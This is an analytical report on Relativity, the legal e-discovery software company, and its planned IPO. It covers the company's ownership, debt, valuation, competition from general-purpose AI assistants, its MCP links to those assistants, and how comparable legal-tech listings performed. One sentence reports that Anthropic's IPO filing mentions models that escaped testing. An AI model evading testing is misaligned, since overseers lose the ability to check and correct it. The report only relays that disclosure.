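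Estimating revenue by multiplying the volume of data by a list price works even less well. At Sky Discovery's lowest rate for review hosting, £6 per gigabyte a month, Relativity's 93 million gigabytes would bring in about £6.7 billion a year, far out of line with the research budget. Much of the data must be in cheaper storage or under large discounts, and without knowing how much, nobody can reliably estimate revenue from the volume.

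### Acquisitions and Rel Labs

In October 2025 Saunders admitted that Relativity had not been good at integrating the companies it bought and was not ready for more acquisitions. Eight months later it bought Gavel, which makes legal drafting software. According to the press release in LawFuel's *Relativity’s Legal AI Play Takes Aim at Microsoft Word* (2026), Relativity plans to let lawyers open work from Relativity in Word, edit it there and sync the changes back to the case.

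Brown told Kaplan (2026), in *Leadership perspectives from RelFest London 2026*, that lawyers were already exporting more and more witness summaries and deposition outlines to Word. He called Gavel a "very small, budding business" that had won its users one lawyer at a time, so it will probably have little immediate effect on revenue. If the integration works, lawyers could use Relativity for their daily drafting, where charging by the amount of stored data would be less natural.

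Rel Labs, which Relativity launched in October 2025, invests in legal technology startups instead of buying them. In February 2026, Relativity announced a stake in Patlytics, which makes AI software for patent work. Patlytics raised $40 million in April in a round led by SignalFire, and Relativity was one of seven named investors, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Rel Labs has also backed Advocacy; Courtroom, which simulates how judges and jurors might react to a case; and Newcode, which builds AI workflows for law firms.

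Relativity did not say at the launch how much it would invest. The stakes may give it early access to useful products, but they bring in no regular income unless the startups pay dividends or sell through its platform. In an earlier attempt to expand, Relativity planned in 2021 to put more resources into Trace, its software for monitoring employees' communications, but by December 2022 it was laying off staff and phasing out its surveillance product, according to *The First 100 Days* (Wilkins, 2023).

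## Who owns Relativity, what does it owe and what might it be worth?

Relativity's largest known shareholder is the private equity firm Silver Lake, which bought a minority stake in 2021 in a deal that valued the company at about $3.6 billion. In January 2026 Relativity borrowed $720 million, mainly to replace an older and more expensive loan. Two months later, press reports put its possible value in an IPO at about $4 billion.

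### The founder and two investment firms

Andrew Sieja took no outside money until ICONIQ invested $125 million in 2015, so he probably owned most of the company until then. According to Built In Chicago, Relativity raised no more until Silver Lake invested in 2021. Global Legal Post's *Legal data intelligence firm Relativity confidentially files for US IPO* reports that Sieja is still on the board. He also runs OnDean, a firm he founded in 2020 that invests in legal technology, among other things. If OnDean owns part of a company that does business with Relativity, the prospectus may have to disclose it.

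Silver Lake and Relativity never published the price of Silver Lake's stake in Relativity. PE Insights' *Silver Lake to Invest in Legal and Compliance Software Firm Relativity* reports that unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal the deal would make Silver Lake the largest shareholder. Relativity later called the purchase a "substantial minority investment".

If Silver Lake, the largest shareholder, owned less than half of Relativity after the deal, nobody held a majority. Sieja's stake must have been smaller, but he and ICONIQ together may have owned more than half. Shares issued to staff since then could have changed these proportions.

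Srivastava reports that Relativity has raised roughly $2.35 billion to date, or about $2.2 billion without ICONIQ's $125 million. If Silver Lake had paid all of that for shares in a company worth $3.6 billion, it would own about 62%, which is not a minority stake, so the total probably includes loans. Subtracting the $920 million refinancing of January 2026 leaves about $1.3 billion, or 36% of $3.6 billion. That would fit a large minority stake, but if the total also includes older loans, Silver Lake paid less.

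Silver Lake may have bought some of its shares from Sieja, ICONIQ or employees, in which case that money did not go to Relativity. But Relativity said in 2021 that the investment would help it grow faster, which suggests that it issued at least some new shares.

Silver Lake may not hold common stock, either. Its portfolio page, *Relativity*, lists the company as a current investment under two strategies, Silver Lake Partners and Alpine. Alpine specialises in structured investments such as preferred stock and convertible debt, which usually give the investor some protection if a company loses value. Preferred stock normally converts into common stock at an IPO, and the conversion terms can affect how much of the company everyone else owns.

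### $3.5 billion or $3.6 billion?

Most reports put the 2021 valuation at $3.6 billion. The exception, *Data Intelligence Company Relativity Confidentially Files for IPO* (Ambrogi, 2026), gives $3.5 billion. This looks like a slip, because the article links the figure to Ambrogi's earlier report, *Investment in Relativity Puts the E-Discovery Company's Valuation at Reported $3.6 Billion* (2021), which gives the higher number and credits it to the Wall Street Journal.

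Axios' *Relativity IPO would test battered software market* (2026) also gives $3.6 billion, as does Srivastava, who took it from PitchBook, a company that collects data on private investments. These sources may not be independent, since PitchBook could have taken the number from the press. $3.6 billion is the better figure, but it is unofficial because Relativity and Silver Lake did not give a valuation in their announcement.

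### What "Class A" may mean

The label may mean that insiders will hold Class B shares with more votes each. Suppose insiders hold 30 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 70 million Class A shares with one vote each. The insiders own 30% of the company but cast 300 million of the 370 million votes, or 81%. They could approve a takeover even if every other shareholder voted against it.

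Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange treat a business as a "controlled company" if one holder, or a group acting together, has more than half the votes for directors. They exempt controlled companies from some rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Silver Lake, Sieja and ICONIQ could form such a group if they agreed to vote together and had enough votes between them.

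A Class B share typically loses its extra votes and becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. Some companies also end the extra votes after a set number of years.

The label could also come from a tax arrangement called an "Up-C". Some businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners pay tax on the profits themselves. To go public, the owners can create a new corporation that holds part of the LLC. The public buys Class A shares in the corporation. The earlier owners keep their stakes in the LLC and receive Class B shares, which carry votes but no right to profits.

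In an Up-C, each Class B share may have only one vote, so the earlier owners do not necessarily gain extra control. But the corporation often promises to pay them most of certain tax savings, typically 85%, and that money does not go to the public shareholders.

BDC·info's *Blue Owl Technology Income Corp*, a list of one lending fund's investments, lists Relativity's borrower as Relativity ODA LLC. Borrowing through an LLC makes an Up-C possible, but many ordinary corporations also borrow through an LLC they own. Form S-1 would settle the matter, because it must describe each class of stock and list the holdings of directors and of anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares.

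### The $920 million refinancing

Srivastava reports that Relativity had completed a $920 million debt refinancing by January 2026. Global Legal Post, citing the credit rating agency S&P Global, says it consisted of a $720 million loan and a $200 million revolving credit facility. Private Equity Wire's *JPMorgan-led refinancing cuts Relativity's private debt costs*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, gives the same figure for the loan.

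Relativity received the loan as a single sum. It can borrow up to $200 million from the revolving facility, repay it and borrow again. Relativity therefore owed $720 million after the refinancing, plus whatever it had drawn from the facility, an amount it has not disclosed.

The $720 million is a first-lien loan, which means its lenders have the first claim on the assets Relativity has pledged. If the company defaulted and those assets sold for $500 million, the lenders would take all the proceeds, leaving none for shareholders.

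The new loan replaced private credit, which is money lent directly to a company by investment funds. The earlier lenders included funds run by Blackstone, Apollo, Blue Owl and Ares. Their loan was a "unitranche", which combines senior and junior debt at a single interest rate. JPMorgan Chase led the group of banks that sold the new loan to a wider range of investors.

The interest rate on the new loan is 2.75 percentage points above a benchmark, which Octus' *Americas Leveraged Finance Weekly* (2026) identifies as SOFR, a measure of the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. According to BDC·info, the old loan cost 4.50 points over its benchmark, so the refinancing cut Relativity's margin over the benchmark by 1.75 points.

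Bloomberg calculated that this would save at least $12.3 million a year, which is about 1.7% of the new loan:

12.3 / 720 ≈ 0.017

A cut of 1.75 points on the whole $720 million would save $12.6 million. The lower figure would fit an old loan of about $703 million. Private Equity Wire says only part of the new loan went towards repaying the old one, and the remaining $17 million or so could have covered fees and working capital.

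If the benchmark is 4%, Relativity pays 6.75% interest, or $48.6 million a year. At the old margin, the same debt would have cost it $61.2 million a year. The $48.6 million would be roughly 6% to 10% of revenue, if the rough revenue estimate based on its research budget is right. A one-point rise in the benchmark would add $7.2 million a year. Artificial Lawyer describes Relativity as very stable and profitable but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot compare the interest with its profits.

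Relativity also has longer to repay the new loan, which runs for seven years, until about January 2033. The old loan was due in May 2029. Investors paid 99.75 cents for each dollar of the new loan, so Relativity received $718.2 million before fees and must repay $720 million. The banks had first offered the loan at 99.5 cents, and the higher price brought the company another $1.8 million.

Relativity borrowed when conditions were good. Banks had been winning business back from private lenders. They arranged $979.8 billion of widely sold loans in 2025, while private credit totaled $140 billion, according to Goodwin's *Debt Download* (2026). About half of the banks' total was existing loans being repriced, so the gap in other lending was smaller.

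Soon afterwards, yields on the 50 largest high-yield software bonds rose by about two percentage points between January and late March before partly falling back, Octus (2026) reports. Relativity has a loan rather than a bond, but a rate two points higher would have cost it another $14.4 million a year, more than the refinancing saved. Loans to Consilio, one of Relativity's biggest service providers, lost value after Anthropic released legal tools, according to Octus' *AI-Driven Software Slump Creates Openings for Private Credit Investors*.

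### About $750 million at about $4 billion

In March 2026, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Relativity's IPO could raise about $750 million and value the company at about $4 billion. The Chicago Business Journal repeated the figures, and Hoodline took them from the Journal for an article it labels as AI-assisted. The figures are at best an early estimate, since Relativity had not yet set the size or price of the offering.

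If the figures are right, investors would buy about 19% of the company, assuming that the $4 billion is the value of all its shares after the offering. The valuation would be 11% higher than in March 2021, which works out at about 2% a year over five years:

(4.0 / 3.6)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.021

US consumer prices rose faster than that, so the valuation would have fallen after inflation.

If the $4 billion includes the money from the offering, and all $750 million comes from new shares, the existing owners' part of the company would be worth $3.25 billion, about 10% less than the whole company was worth in 2021.

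Debt complicates the comparison further, because some valuations count only a company's shares, while others add its debt and subtract its cash. Suppose the $4 billion counts only the shares. If the owners sold existing shares, adding the $720 million loan would value the business at about $4.7 billion, less any cash it holds. If Relativity sold new shares, the $750 million it raised would roughly offset the loan, and the business would be worth about $4 billion, less its other cash. It is unclear from the 2021 press reports which kind of valuation the $3.6 billion was.

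### Who would receive the money

Relativity would receive the money from any new shares it sold, while existing owners would receive the money from any of their own shares they sold. Selling new shares would reduce the existing owners' percentage of the company but give the company more cash.

The table shows how much the mix of new and existing shares in the IPO matters to Silver Lake and the lenders. It assumes that Relativity has 80 million shares, that Silver Lake owns 28 million of them (35%), and that the IPO consists of 20 million shares at $40 each. The share numbers are invented, but the $800 million total is close to the reported size. The table also assumes that Silver Lake supplies 70% of any existing shares sold and that Relativity uses its proceeds, ignoring fees, to repay its $720 million loan.

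| Shares in the offering | Relativity receives | Silver Lake receives | Silver Lake's stake afterwards | Loan left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million new | $800 million | Nothing | 28% | None |
| 10 million new, 10 million existing | $400 million | $280 million | 23% | $320 million |
| 20 million existing | Nothing | $560 million | 17.5% | $720 million |

Selling existing shares would give Silver Lake cash straight away. Private equity funds usually have to return money to their own investors after about ten years, and Silver Lake has owned its stake for more than five. But new investors may ask why the owner who knows the company best wants to sell, and they may push for a lower price or for more of the money to go to Relativity.

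Silver Lake would also benefit from an offering of only new shares. In the first row of the table, it receives no cash but keeps 28 million shares, worth $1.12 billion at the IPO price. It can sell them on the exchange once any lock-up ends. Repaying the loan would make those shares less risky, because Relativity would no longer owe interest on it if business worsened. At the assumed rate of 6.75%, the company would save $48.6 million a year.

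If Relativity used the proceeds this way, its lenders would get their money back early. An investor who had bought part of the loan for 95 cents on the dollar during a slump would receive the full dollar. Lenders who considered the loan safe might be less pleased, because they would have to find another borrower who paid as much interest.

A sale of existing shares would not repay any debt. It would still help the lenders somewhat, because a listed company can raise more money from shareholders if it gets into trouble. If Relativity sold new shares, it could spend the proceeds on acquisitions or AI development and leave the loan in place. The lenders would then depend on Relativity spending the money well.

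JPMorgan led the January refinancing and is among the banks Bloomberg Law named for the IPO. Under the rules of FINRA, which supervises US brokers, an underwriter has a conflict of interest if at least 5% of the net proceeds go towards repaying its own loans to the company, and the prospectus must then disclose the conflict prominently. JPMorgan may have sold all of its share of the $720 million loan, but banks that arrange such deals often keep part of the revolving facility.

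## Do general-purpose AI models threaten Relativity's business?

General-purpose AI models threaten Relativity's newer tools for drafting and answering questions more than its core business of processing and reviewing large document collections. In that core business, the more immediate threat comes from other e-discovery companies, which can use the same models.

### The fall in legal software shares

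On 30 January 2026, the AI company Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, including one for legal tasks. On 3 February, investors sold shares in legal and business information companies.

In *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, Goodman reports that LegalZoom, which sells online legal services to consumers and small businesses, lost nearly 20%. Wolters Kluwer fell 13%. *Anthropic's Claude Legal Plugin* reports that RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell 14%, its steepest one-day drop since 1988. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, fell as much as 18% during the day, though Goodman puts its loss at about 15%.

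The selloff spread to companies with little or no legal business. DIGIT reports that shares fell 13% at London Stock Exchange Group, 10% at the accounting software company Sage and 7% at the credit reporting company Experian. DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe lost between 7% and 11%.

Some shares kept falling after that day. Thomson Reuters shares fell more than 30% over the whole selloff, according to a Thomson Reuters article in Fortune (2026). When Relativity announced its filing six weeks later, Artificial Lawyer noted that some companies had still not recovered all their losses.

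In *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact*, Killacky (2026) followed LegalZoom, Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer until 6 May. Only LegalZoom continued to decline after the first crash. By 6 May its shares cost $6.71, down 34% from $10.22.

On 24 February, Anthropic also announced partnerships with LegalZoom, Harvey and Intapp. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) says the company avoided a similar selloff by signalling that it would work alongside existing legal software.

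### Why one plug-in worried investors

The legal plug-in helped Claude review contracts, track compliance, prepare briefings and sort confidentiality agreements by how much attention they needed. None of these tasks is e-discovery. The plug-in was mostly written instructions for a model that customers could already use, and Anthropic said licensed attorneys should check the results.

Anthropic had been selling its models to legal software companies, and then it began offering a legal product of its own. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* explains that the threat was less to Thomson Reuters' legal database than to its software for automating lawyers' work, which the company was relying on for growth.

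Investors did not have to expect customers to leave for the shares to fall this far. In a simple valuation formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require (*r*) and the long-term growth rate (*g*):

price = payout / (*r* − *g*)

If *r* is 9% and *g* is 5%, the share is worth 25 times the payout. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4.3%, it is worth about 21 times the payout, or 15% less. The February falls are consistent with a modest loss of confidence in distant profits. The falls are weak evidence of how much business any of these companies will lose, and even weaker evidence about Relativity, which does different work. ComplexDiscovery cautioned that early market reactions can overstate near-term disruption.

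In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool*, Andy Wishart, chief product officer of the contract software company Agiloft, called the plug-in a first version. He did not consider Anthropic a direct competitor but expected it to build more legal tools. Anthropic did so on 12 May, when it launched Claude for Legal, with 12 plug-ins for different areas of practice and at least 20 connections to other companies' products. Relativity took part in the launch.

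### The case that Relativity is exposed

Relativity depends on OpenAI's language models, which its competitors can also buy. A new model that reads documents more accurately can therefore improve its competitors' products as well as its own. A law firm that buys directly from a model maker may also get new models sooner, because it does not have to wait for Relativity to test them.

Having a model read the documents has also become cheap. Model makers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If each of Holt's one million documents, together with the lawyers' instructions, comes to 5,000 tokens, the total is 5 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the model could read them all for $5,000, plus the charge for writing its answers. A programmer or an AI coding agent could write a short program that sends the model one document at a time, much as aiR for Review does.

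That program would replace only the middle of the process. Holt's lawyers would still need software to process the files beforehand and to prepare the production for Calder afterwards. They also couldn't put everything into a chat with an AI assistant, because a model that can take in a million tokens at once has room for fewer than 700 documents if they average 1,500 tokens each, not counting the instructions.

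Model makers now also sell directly to law firms. In April, Anthropic signed a multi-year agreement with the London law firm Freshfields. The agreement gave all 5,700 users in the firm's 33 offices access to Claude. City AM's *Magic circle Freshfields to co-build legal AI with Anthropic* reports that usage rose 500% in the first six weeks, although new tools start from a low base. The two companies are also building legal AI workflows together. The Law Gazette argues that this could let both compete with specialist legal tools, and that it gives other firms more reason to consider building their own.

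Freshfields (2026) lists research, contract review, drafting and due diligence among its main uses for Claude, but not e-discovery. Due diligence is the most similar to e-discovery, because lawyers checking a company before a takeover also have to read a large set of documents. Freshfields is still testing specialist software, including a new version of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel that uses Anthropic's technology. Law firms often bill clients for e-discovery but pay for general AI tools themselves, so spending on Claude does not necessarily reduce spending on Relativity.

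Relativity is more likely to lose business from small cases. On Anthropic's sales page *Claude for legal teams*, a user describes building a litigation platform for a real trial with almost no coding background. Anthropic chose that testimonial, and software that works for one trial may not handle hundreds of cases and outside reviewers. But a firm with 5,000 documents and one careful lawyer may not need a full e-discovery platform.

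Harvey and Legora sell AI for legal research, drafting and document analysis. GMT8 Press reports that investors have valued Harvey at $11 billion, that Harvey claims about 100,000 lawyers as users, and that Legora serves more than 1,000 law firms and legal teams. Both compete with Relativity in areas where it is trying to expand through aiR for Case Strategy, claiR and its purchase of Gavel, though neither is mainly an e-discovery company. A law firm that already pays for Harvey may see little reason to buy another drafting tool from Relativity.

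These companies face the same problem as Relativity, because they also build on other companies' models. Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026) says the May launch made founders worry about any business that sits between a model and its user. But Chris Audet, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* that both foundation models and the applications built on them are necessary. Even if he is right, customers could choose a competitor's application.

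### What protects it, and from whom

Relativity already holds the evidence in its customers' current cases, along with the lawyers' decisions about it. The files are easy to move. Copying Holt's 250 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second would take about 42 minutes. Moving the coding decisions, privilege notes, redactions and history of changes is harder, and few lawyers would risk it mid-lawsuit. A new case has none of that history, so a law firm can start it on any platform.

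Axios reported that bankers think investors would still buy shares in software companies with proprietary data, growing use of AI and customers who stay, and it counted data among Relativity's strengths. But Relativity's data belongs to its customers. Thomson Reuters can sell any lawyer access to Westlaw, whereas Relativity cannot sell Holt's emails. Holding that data makes customers slower to leave, but it does not give Relativity content that competitors lack.

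A model maker could match the permissions and some of the audit records fairly easily. Relativity says Claude Enterprise, for example, already keeps activity logs and conversations. Those logs show what a user asked the AI. Lawyers also need a history of each document that shows who marked it privileged, who changed that decision and whether the document was sent to the other side.

Processing at scale is more difficult, because evidence arrives in hundreds of file types and a mistake can hide a document from every later step. Microsoft's Purview and Google's Vault can already preserve, search and export messages from the companies' own office software, where much of the evidence is created. They are less suited to cases that also involve phones, paper and other companies' chat services.

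US agencies generally require cloud software to pass FedRAMP, the federal government's security review, and the government version of Relativity's platform has passed. The review takes time and money, which keeps out small startups, but Everlaw has also passed, and Google has approval for Gemini.

Lawyers call a process defensible if they can explain and justify it to a court. Relativity has an advantage in defensibility because Redgrave has tested Relativity's tool in public and LinkedIn has used it in a case that produced a favourable ruling. A cautious lawyer may prefer software that a judge has already seen. But the LinkedIn ruling did not depend on the brand of software, and lawyers can draw a random sample of the documents that any system discards. Redgrave's test documents are also public, so a model maker could commission its own test on them.

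Everlaw, Reveal and DISCO can already match most of these protections. They process files, control access, record reviewers' decisions and produce documents, and all three sell review tools that use language models. A customer who switches from Relativity to one of them loses much less than one who tries to manage a lawsuit with a chatbot.

The large number of people who know how to run Relativity would be the hardest thing for these rivals to copy. Its academic programme alone has worked with more than 115 universities, law schools and other courses since 2012. AI may weaken this advantage too, because a platform that accepts requests in plain English needs fewer trained specialists.

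### What Anthropic says in its IPO filing

On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) publicly filed a Form S-1 for its own IPO, and it intends to list on Nasdaq. It updated the filing on 10 November with information about its connections to legal technology, according to Law360's *What Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals About Legal Tech Ties*.

Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic's filing also covers its possible liability for what its AI agents do, an open Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and models that escaped testing. These risks matter to a law firm deciding how much an agent may do without supervision.

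Liability risks do not prevent Anthropic from entering e-discovery. In US federal courts, a lawyer or the party itself, not the software company, must sign discovery responses after a reasonable inquiry. But a model maker worried about liability may prefer to let partners such as Relativity handle work where one missed email can lead to sanctions. Relativity has to consider similar risks with its own AI tools.

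### What passes between an assistant and the platform

In 2026, Relativity connected its platform to four AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an assistant use outside software and data. The connections are for system administrators, who set up cases and control access. Lawyers cannot use them to search or review evidence.

Suppose the administrator at Holt's law firm asks Claude for a list of everyone who can open Holt's workspaces, the separate areas that hold each case. Wehbi, in *Making Administration Conversational with the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, gives a similar request as an example. It works roughly like this:

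1. The administrator signs in to Relativity through Claude, and Relativity's server gives Claude a list of the tools it can use.
2. Claude chooses a tool and sends the server a structured request.
3. The server checks the administrator's permissions, runs the request and records it under the administrator's name.
4. The server returns the names of the workspaces, groups and users, and Claude turns them into a report.

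Simplified, and with an invented tool name, Claude's request might be:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_workspace_access",
            "arguments": {"client": "Holt"}}}
```

Holt's emails stay on the platform, but the names of its cases and the people working on them go to Claude. Those names can be sensitive if, for example, a company is secretly investigating one of its own directors. Relativity warns in *Anthropic Claude*, a June manual page, that connecting the assistant gives a third party access to the customer's Relativity system. It adds that Anthropic may use conversations from free Claude accounts for training by default. Relativity does not block free accounts, so each customer has to set its own rule on using them.

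The links do not all cover the same functions:

| Assistant | Link announced in 2026 | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Mid-May | Create clients, matters and workspaces; manage groups and permissions; run usage reports |
| Gemini Enterprise | 25 August | The same functions as with Claude |
| Microsoft Copilot | 31 August | Copilot Chat: look up information and run reports only. Copilot Cowork: also create, edit and delete |
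| ChatGPT Enterprise | 17 September | Set up matters, organise workspaces, and manage access and workflows |

Relativity planned to add more than reporting to Copilot Chat before the end of the year.

The assistants also differ in whether they ask before making a change. Claude Code and Copilot Cowork ask the administrator to confirm certain actions. According to the June manual, Claude's website and Claude Cowork carry them out immediately. Relativity's *Microsoft Copilot* describes changes made through the link as permanent. The administrator might ask Claude to add "the Calder team" to a workspace, meaning Holt's own reviewers on the Calder case. If Claude instead added a similarly named group of outside consultants, they could see privileged emails before anyone noticed. The audit record would show the mistake only after it had happened.

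### Do the links make Relativity easier to replace?

General-purpose AI models probably neither help nor hurt Relativity's business much for now, because they save administrators time while lawyers continue to work in Relativity's platform. Relativity's *The Model Context Protocol* presents the platform as the "system of record", where general-purpose assistants set up cases and Relativity's own AI analyses the evidence.

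On 17 September, the day Relativity announced its ChatGPT link, Everlaw announced one that goes further by reaching the case documents themselves. A lawyer can ask ChatGPT which documents relate to a person, company or event and get answers with links to the evidence, according to *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin* (Sullivan, 2026). ChatGPT can access only what that lawyer can access in Everlaw.

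On Everlaw, Holt's lawyers could therefore ask ChatGPT who decided to end Calder's contract. With Relativity's link, they would have to open the platform and ask aiR Assist instead. Sullivan says Everlaw's documents do not have to be exported or copied into ChatGPT. But ChatGPT can only reason about text it receives, so the relevant passages must still reach it, and some clients may not allow that. Everlaw also expects to add more sophisticated searches later, which suggests the current ones are fairly basic.

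Relativity's caution protects its own AI tools, especially claiR, from direct comparison with ChatGPT and Claude, but it may also drive away customers who want one assistant for everything. Wehbi says Relativity expects to extend the links to more of the legal work over time.

If lawyers start using Relativity through ChatGPT, the platform could become both more useful and easier to replace. A lawyer who does everything in ChatGPT would notice little difference if the firm moved its next case from Relativity to Everlaw, because they would still ask the same questions on the same screen. The firm could then choose between platforms mainly on price, security and the quality of their processing.

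Relativity charges by volume of data, which gives it some protection because it still gets paid when lawyers read the evidence through another company's assistant. Software companies that charge per user are more exposed, since customers can cancel accounts that nobody uses. But if lawyers stopped using Relativity's own AI, the company would find it harder to justify charging more per gigabyte than its rivals.

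The links could even reduce what some customers pay. Wehbi suggests asking an assistant which matters are inactive but not archived. An administrator who gets that list every month can move old cases into cheaper storage sooner.

AI assistants also create new evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over employees' conversations with them. Shigenobu's *Navigating the New Frontier of Conversational AI Evidence* describes these conversations as a new category of data. The conversations will probably add more to review work than to storage fees. If 20 employees each have 20 conversations a day, averaging 10 kilobytes, they produce 100,000 conversations, or about one gigabyte, in a working year of 250 days. Storing that gigabyte would bring Relativity $12 a month at the invented price from the earlier example.

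## How have investors treated legal technology companies and new listings?

Of the three legal technology companies that listed in the US in 2021, Intapp trades well above its offer price, while DISCO and LegalZoom have each lost more than 80%. IPOs raised record sums in 2026, but most of the money went to SpaceX and Anthropic. Several smaller companies postponed their offerings because they could not sell shares at the price they wanted.

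### The three listings of 2021

LegalZoom and Intapp both began trading on 30 June 2021, and DISCO followed three weeks later, selling its shares at $32 each. DISCO is the closest match for Relativity because it also sells e-discovery software. In March 2026 Axios reported that DISCO had listed at a value of nearly $2.4 billion and was down 90%. The shares have since recovered a little. On 4 November they reached $6.03, which valued the company at $391 million, according to *CS Disco (NYSE:LAW) Releases Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.06 EPS* (Walen, 2026). That price is 81% below the offer price.

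DISCO's market value has fallen 84% from Axios' figure of $2.4 billion. That valuation would require 75 million shares at $32 each, but DISCO has only about 65 million even now. Axios' figure probably reflects the higher price at which the shares first traded, or includes staff options.

DISCO's business did better in 2026 than its share price suggests. Third-quarter revenue was $45.3 million, up 15% from a year earlier excluding a one-off item, and the company called this its strongest growth in four years. Revenue from its generative AI tools more than tripled. Relativity can no longer report separate sales for its main AI tools because it now includes them in its standard price.

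DISCO still makes a net loss, equal to about 24% of revenue. It broke even in the third quarter only on "adjusted EBITDA", a measure of profit that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and usually the cost of paying staff in shares.

Intapp sells software that helps law firms, accountants and investment firms with business tasks such as checking for conflicts of interest and recording time. It went public at $26 a share, which valued it at about $1.6 billion. The shares traded at $45.10 on 25 November 2026, according to Earnings Feed's filings page, *INTA*. That was a gain of 73% on the offer price, or roughly 11% a year.

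Edgeman (2026) reports in *Intapp Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* that Intapp's subscription revenue rose 29% in its latest quarter, but its total revenue rose only 16%. Customers preparing to move to the cloud were signing shorter contracts for software on their own machines. A company can usually count much of a long licence as revenue at the start but counts a cloud subscription month by month, so the move temporarily holds back reported revenue.

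A company's shares can fall on a weak forecast even when its underlying business is growing. *Intapp (NASDAQ:INTA) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.04 EPS* (Edgeman, 2026) attributes an 8.9% fall in Intapp's shares on 27 October mainly to a weak forecast for the next quarter. Relativity is moving its own remaining server customers to the cloud and may have to explain similar figures.

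LegalZoom sold its shares at $28 in its IPO, which valued the company at about $5.4 billion. On 10 November 2026, Citigroup's analysts cut their price target to $5.50, which was 16.65% above the market price (Jones, 2026, *LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Stock Gets Price Target Reduction from Citigroup*). The shares therefore traded at about $4.71, 83% below the IPO price.

Much of that loss was recent. The shares traded at $6.91 on 4 November, according to Walen's *LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Issues Earnings Results, Meets Estimates* (2026). They fell 15.4% the next morning after LegalZoom lowered its profit forecast for the year, as FinancialContent's *Why LegalZoom (LZ) shares are trading lower today* (2026) reports.

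| | DISCO | Intapp | LegalZoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 2021 | $32 | $26 | $28 |
| Value at listing | Nearly $2.4 billion | About $1.6 billion | About $5.4 billion |
| Latest share price found | $6.03 (4 November) | $45.10 (25 November) | About $4.71 (10 November) |
| Change since the offer | −81% | +73% | −83% |
| Value at that price | $391 million | About $3.5 billion | About $0.8 billion |
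| Revenue growth, latest quarter | 15% | 16% | 2.6% |
| Net profit or loss, as a share of revenue | −24% | −7% | +2% |

### Why the results differed

LegalZoom is the only one of the three that makes a net profit, but its shares have fallen the most. Profit mattered less to how well each company did than how fast its revenue grew and how much investors had originally paid for that revenue.

A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. Investors often use it for software companies because many of these companies have no profit to compare. A company worth $1 billion with yearly revenue of $200 million has a multiple of 5.

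In 2021 investors paid roughly 21 times that year's revenue for DISCO, nine times for LegalZoom and seven times for Intapp. Those multiples are now about 2.2, 1.0 and 5.4, respectively, based on the latest quarter's revenue times four. DISCO's revenue has grown by more than half since 2021, from $114 million to a yearly rate of $181 million, but not enough to offset the 90% fall in its multiple. Intapp's revenue has tripled, and its multiple started lower and has fallen less.

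Interest rates were close to zero in 2021, which made distant profits look more valuable and raised the share prices of almost all fast-growing software companies. Higher rates then hurt all three. Intapp coped better partly because its customers keep buying more. Its "net revenue retention" for cloud products is 123%, so customers who paid $100 a year ago now pay $123 on average, counting those who left as paying nothing.

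LegalZoom has to keep finding new customers, which has become harder. Its revenue from one-off transactions fell 14% in the third quarter, which Walen links to problems with online search traffic. It helped form about 110,000 companies, 13% fewer than a year earlier. Its subscription revenue grew 11%, but in August the company had already cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $820 million to $800 million, according to StockStory's *LegalZoom’s (NASDAQ:LZ) Q2 CY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). Referrals from AI assistants are growing quickly from a very small base.

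DISCO's difficulties were partly specific to the company. *Relativity files for IPO*, an article on the site Legal Technology, describes major redundancies at the company and the departure of its founder, Kiwi Camara. An investment of $1,000 in LegalZoom shares in November 2021 was worth $238 five years later. The same article calls LegalZoom's performance strong until recently, which may be true of its sales but not of its shares.

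Intapp's experience is probably the most relevant to Relativity. Law firms already use Relativity's software widely, so an investor would want to know how much existing customers increase their spending each year. LegalZoom's problem with search traffic hardly applies to Relativity, which sells to large law firms and service providers.

### Harvey, Clio and Legora

Investors have paid much higher multiples for private legal AI companies. In September 2026 Harvey raised $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*), up from an earlier $11 billion. Cofounder Winston Weinberg said Harvey had more than 3,000 customers and more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue.

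Annual recurring revenue is the amount that the subscriptions in force at one moment would bring in over a year. For a fast-growing company, this is more than it has earned in the past year. If Harvey's annual recurring revenue had grown steadily from $200 million to $400 million over 12 months, the company would have earned about $300 million in that time.

Harvey's $15.5 billion valuation also differs from a stock market price. The new investors' $550 million bought only about 3.5% of the company. Investors in such rounds usually receive preferred stock, whose protection against losses makes a high valuation easier to accept. Investors who think Harvey is overvalued have no easy way to bet against it, whereas they can sell DISCO shares short.

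Harvey has held preliminary meetings about a listing with its regular lawyers, Latham & Watkins, but has no imminent plans to go public, according to Lewallen (2026) in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential listing*. Its rival Legora has said openly that it wants to go public when the time is right.

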